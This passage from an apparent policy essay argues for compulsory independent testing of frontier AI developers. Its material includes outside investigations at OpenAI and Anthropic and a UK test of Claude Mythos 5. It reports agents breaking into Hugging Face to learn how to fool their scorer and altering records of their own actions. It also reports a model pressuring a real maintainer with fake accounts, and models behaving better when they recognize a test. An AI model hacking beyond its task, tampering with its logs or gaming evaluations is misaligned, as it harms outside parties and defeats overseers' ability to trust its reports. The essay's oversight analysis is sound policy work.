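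Sacks's motives have also drawn questions. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of Silicon Valley with their own stake in light regulation. It also raised the question of whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of AI while spending billions to advance it. Both are fair questions, but answering them wouldn't show whether a particular testing rule is good.

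Some opponents of strict rules do not base their case on motives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed regulation and President Trump to be ready to veto it. He sees this as a chance for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he also expects a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

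### What polls show

In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December 2026, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The first figure offers only limited support for compulsory testing, because both people who want a licensing law and people content with the voluntary White House accord could have said yes to "guardrails". The distrust of company leaders is a better argument for an outside tester.

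A Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, came closer to measuring support for compulsory testing. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. About seven in ten thought independent experts should carry out safety tests, but that question was about who should do the testing. People could want independent experts without wanting a law that compels companies to admit them. The survey also predates the break-ins of 2026, which may have raised support for compulsory testing.

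A more useful poll would describe a specific rule and its downside. Pollsters could ask whether the government should be able to hold back a new AI model for 60 days of testing if Chinese companies could release theirs in the meantime. Support would probably be lower than 91%, but Congress would learn more about what voters would accept.

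## What outside testers have found, and what limited them

The case for compulsory testing depends partly on whether independent testers can find anything important. In 2026 they did at least three times. Some of the limits on their work came from terms companies had set, which a law could change. Others came from the state of the science and would also apply to compulsory testing.

### Six days at OpenAI

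The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that they were attacking another company. OpenAI later brought in three outsiders: two from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged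 that this was unethical and outside their instructions but said it would help the group.

The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. In July, The Decoder had reported OpenAI's account that they did it to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An estimated 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the way the instructions required, so many agents could pass only by cheating. Securing the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main motive. OpenAI's own understanding was changing during the same weeks, so the outside investigators may not deserve all the credit, but the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their work informed its analysis.

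The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days.

The extra days gave the team much more evidence. On the first two visits it had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third it received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The team returned by invitation, which an auditor with a legal right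 to return would not have needed.

Even with six days, the team could not check several important things:

- It could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to that model either.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data.
- Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. Agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, but both were out of scope.
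- The agreement also excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

The last exclusion is the most serious, because the public mainly needs to know whether something similar could happen again. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report. That did little damage here, since the investigators said it had removed nothing important beyond what they flagged in the text.

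A law could fix most of these problems by letting the investigator set the questions and the dates. At present, the investigation is optional. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in did not trigger California's duty to report critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines those incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation.

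A right of access would not solve the problem of the volume of evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models. If all three worked all six days, that is about $22,000 per person per day, which few small nonprofits could afford. A law requiring this kind of work would have to specify who pays for the computing power.

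The AI agents that did the reading were also unreliable. They made errors that the team took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce the danger of collusion, though a developer might refuse to send its transcripts to a rival. An open model running on the investigators' own computers would avoid that problem but would be less capable.

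### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

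METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used an index of scores from many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, the pace without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

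The estimate of "about twice" is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, and much research doesn't have clear answers.

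Still, no outsider could have produced the estimate. The case for acceleration in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, depends on scores from models that Anthropic had not released. With scores from public models alone, a skeptic could argue that there had been one jump but no lasting change of pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its broad conclusions freely, say that redactions had occurred, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz writes that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow progress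 down. That analysis would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

Anthropic's reason for removing material applies to competitors but not to a regulator. However, METR's agreement with Anthropic was private, so no official had a right to see what the company had removed. The FRONTIER Act would give an official that right.

### What the August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private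 version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it understated the acceleration because most readers would have pictured a number well below two. Only someone with both versions could have noticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

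This was METR's second critical review of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Among other weaknesses, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk.

These reviews make Anthropic look worse than a developer that never allowed one, which gives other developers a reason to refuse voluntary testing. If the law required every frontier developer to accept the same review, readers could compare Anthropic's candor with its rivals'.

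### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The third case involved a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

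The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when testers asked about such an attack separately, the model's answers often described it as harmful. A tester who relied on written questions would therefore have overestimated the model's safety.

An earlier outside test had not looked for this kind of conduct. In June, before the model's release, METR (2026) gave the model 38 difficult software tasks and a more open-ended research task, mainly to see how much of an AI researcher's work it could do. METR noticed that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and prioritized poorly. That test could have satisfied a law that required only "an independent test" before release, so the law or its regulations would have to say which kinds of behavior to test for.

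Because the safeguards were off, the British result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers would see such behavior. But it is a reason to worry that models could reach outside systems while being tested. The model reached a real person's project from a government test, just as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a company test. Compulsory testing would mean many more such experiments, and containment rules would need to apply to testers as well as developers.

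### How much confidence an audit can give

None of these three exercises was a full audit of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels that help show how far each one fell short.

At the lower audit levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI, and want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors must see more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

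METR's access to internal data at Anthropic probably reached the second level, but only on one question. The OpenAI investigation is harder to classify. The team saw the agents' raw reasoning and checked how complete its set of transcripts was, which goes beyond relying only on the company's claims. But the team relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and it examined only one week's events.

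Statutes that just require an "audit" don't specify the level. No developer could comply today with a law requiring the fourth level, while an auditor could satisfy a law requiring only the first by taking most of the company's statements on trust. Congress could require the first level for all covered developers and the second for the largest, then let a regulator raise the requirement as methods improve.

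Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors examine a company's hardware and management. They list four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse by people
- unintended behavior by the AI system
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

The OpenAI and British cases both concerned the second. They provide little evidence of how well outsiders can judge a company's defenses against theft, for instance, though specialist security firms have long done that kind of work.

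Another of their principles is that auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. METR fell short of this at Anthropic because its main measurement used the company's version of a public index. METR partly compensated by rerunning the analysis in several ways and publishing the range of results.

### Access, data and computing power

Testers usually ask for more access to a model, and companies usually resist because they fear losing trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how valuable access is compared with the number of questions an auditor can ask the model and the auditor's computing power.

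The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit models. Probes with the least access received only a model's final answers. Those with more access also received the numerical scores behind the answers, and then the model's internal calculations, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers varied all three resources and recorded how well the probes did on three tasks.

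| Task for the auditor | Models examined | Questions allowed | Size of the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | More questions and a bigger probe |
| Detect a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access, especially to the layers nearest the input |
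| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | The first step inside the model, with modest help from the rest |

The second task is the most relevant to compulsory testing because the developer in it is trying to fool the auditor. Voluntary testers can hope that a company is cooperating, but a legal requirement would also cover companies that are not. Access was decisive in this task, and a developer could not make up for a lack of it by allowing more questions. More questions could make up for it in the first task, and an auditor checking for discrimination might reasonably accept them in place of access.

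Deeper access to the model sometimes failed to improve the probes' results on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, while using a bigger probe continued to help. This matters because a frontier model might deceive people in ways that no tester has seen before.

I would not write these rankings into a statute. Most of the models tested were tiny, and the four language models, which had 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, were not frontier models. "Computing power" here meant the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, which is not comparable to the $400,000 worth of model use in the OpenAI investigation. Goyal and colleagues also caution that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. But their results support tying access to the purpose of the audit. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data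 uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not.

Ordinary tests before a release provide much less than that. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. Such a test can establish roughly how capable a model is if the developer is honest, but it would be a poor way to detect a dishonest developer.

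### Models that recognize a test

The strongest technical objection to compulsory testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks but only 0.5% of tasks it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 1.4%, less than a third of the real one. If the next version recognized every test, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%, and the developer could report an improvement even though the model's behavior in real use had not changed.

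A similar problem makes the British follow-up hard to interpret. When the institute ran newer Claude models through the scenario, the models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at detecting tests, or both. Testers can separately examine the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but a model could detect one without mentioning it.

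The agents at OpenAI went further and tried to influence how they would be scored. At least 20% of those in the investigators' set showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations found were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, which is only mildly reassuring because automated systems do much of the checking.

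Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR's 38 tasks for Mythos 5 were among its hardest, but they couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks. When a model nearly aces a test, its score shows only the minimum it can do. By September, METR was relying mainly on the company's own information about the next version and using METR's tests as a supplement. If tests keep falling behind, the results of independent testing will depend increasingly on what the developer chooses to supply.

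### The case for continuous access

Both problems are reasons not to rely on a single test before release. They are weaker arguments against outside scrutiny in general, because an evaluator with continuous access can watch models doing ordinary work, where there is no test for them to recognize.

Continuous access also makes it easier to catch rare behavior. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten. An evaluator who could review 30,000 tasks from the developer's daily work would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The evaluator would need AI to help read that many tasks, which has the weaknesses that Wijk and colleagues described, and would still have to recognize the harmful case.

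Brundage and colleagues want three kinds of review on different schedules. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes from day to day. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire once they no longer held, so a developer could not keep citing a favorable audit of a system it had since changed.

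METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that fell between a single test and permanent access. Over one month, METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at how the companies used their agents instead of waiting for a release. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. It now wants developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

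Continuous access would help more with out-of-date tests than with models that hide their behavior. A model may learn that its developer monitors everyday work as well as tests, and the altered transcripts at OpenAI show the risk of relying on records that agents can reach. Developers would have to keep those records where agents cannot change them, and an auditor could check that they do.

Testing before release would still be worthwhile for some purposes, especially for open models, which developers cannot recall. If a tester finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, that is a good reason to act before release, though not finding this ability would be weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

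### Who could do the work

Probably fewer than ten organizations can examine a frontier developer in this depth today, though nobody keeps an official count. Two are government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute. The private ones with the clearest record are METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Transluce. Accenture may become another through its work at Anthropic.

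*Frontier AI Auditing* names 27 organizations in its author list, but more than half are universities, think tanks and similar bodies that study auditing or policy and do not audit developers for a living. The field of working auditors is therefore smaller than the list might suggest.

METR says on its website that it has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In August 2026 it had staff working on the OpenAI investigation and the Anthropic assessment at the same time, and it published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on September 1. A systematic mistake by METR could affect what the public believes about several companies at once.

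The Anthropic assessment gives a rough idea of how many people compulsory audits would need. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Doing the same at five developers twice a year would take about 275 person-weeks, or six people working full-time, and would answer only one question. Covering ten topics in similar depth would take about 60 people, plus managers and security staff. An accounting firm could easily find 60 auditors, but finding that many people for AI audits would mean hiring many who now work for the developers, or training new ones.

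Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at different levels and in different specialties, and letting organizations form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. That seems more realistic than expecting every auditor to understand biology, network security and the training of language models. A security firm could check the defenses against theft while a group like METR studied the models.

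Paying testers more could attract more of them, but the source of the money matters. Even METR, which takes no payment for assessments like the two described here, depends on donors, free tokens and the goodwill of the companies that give it access. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.
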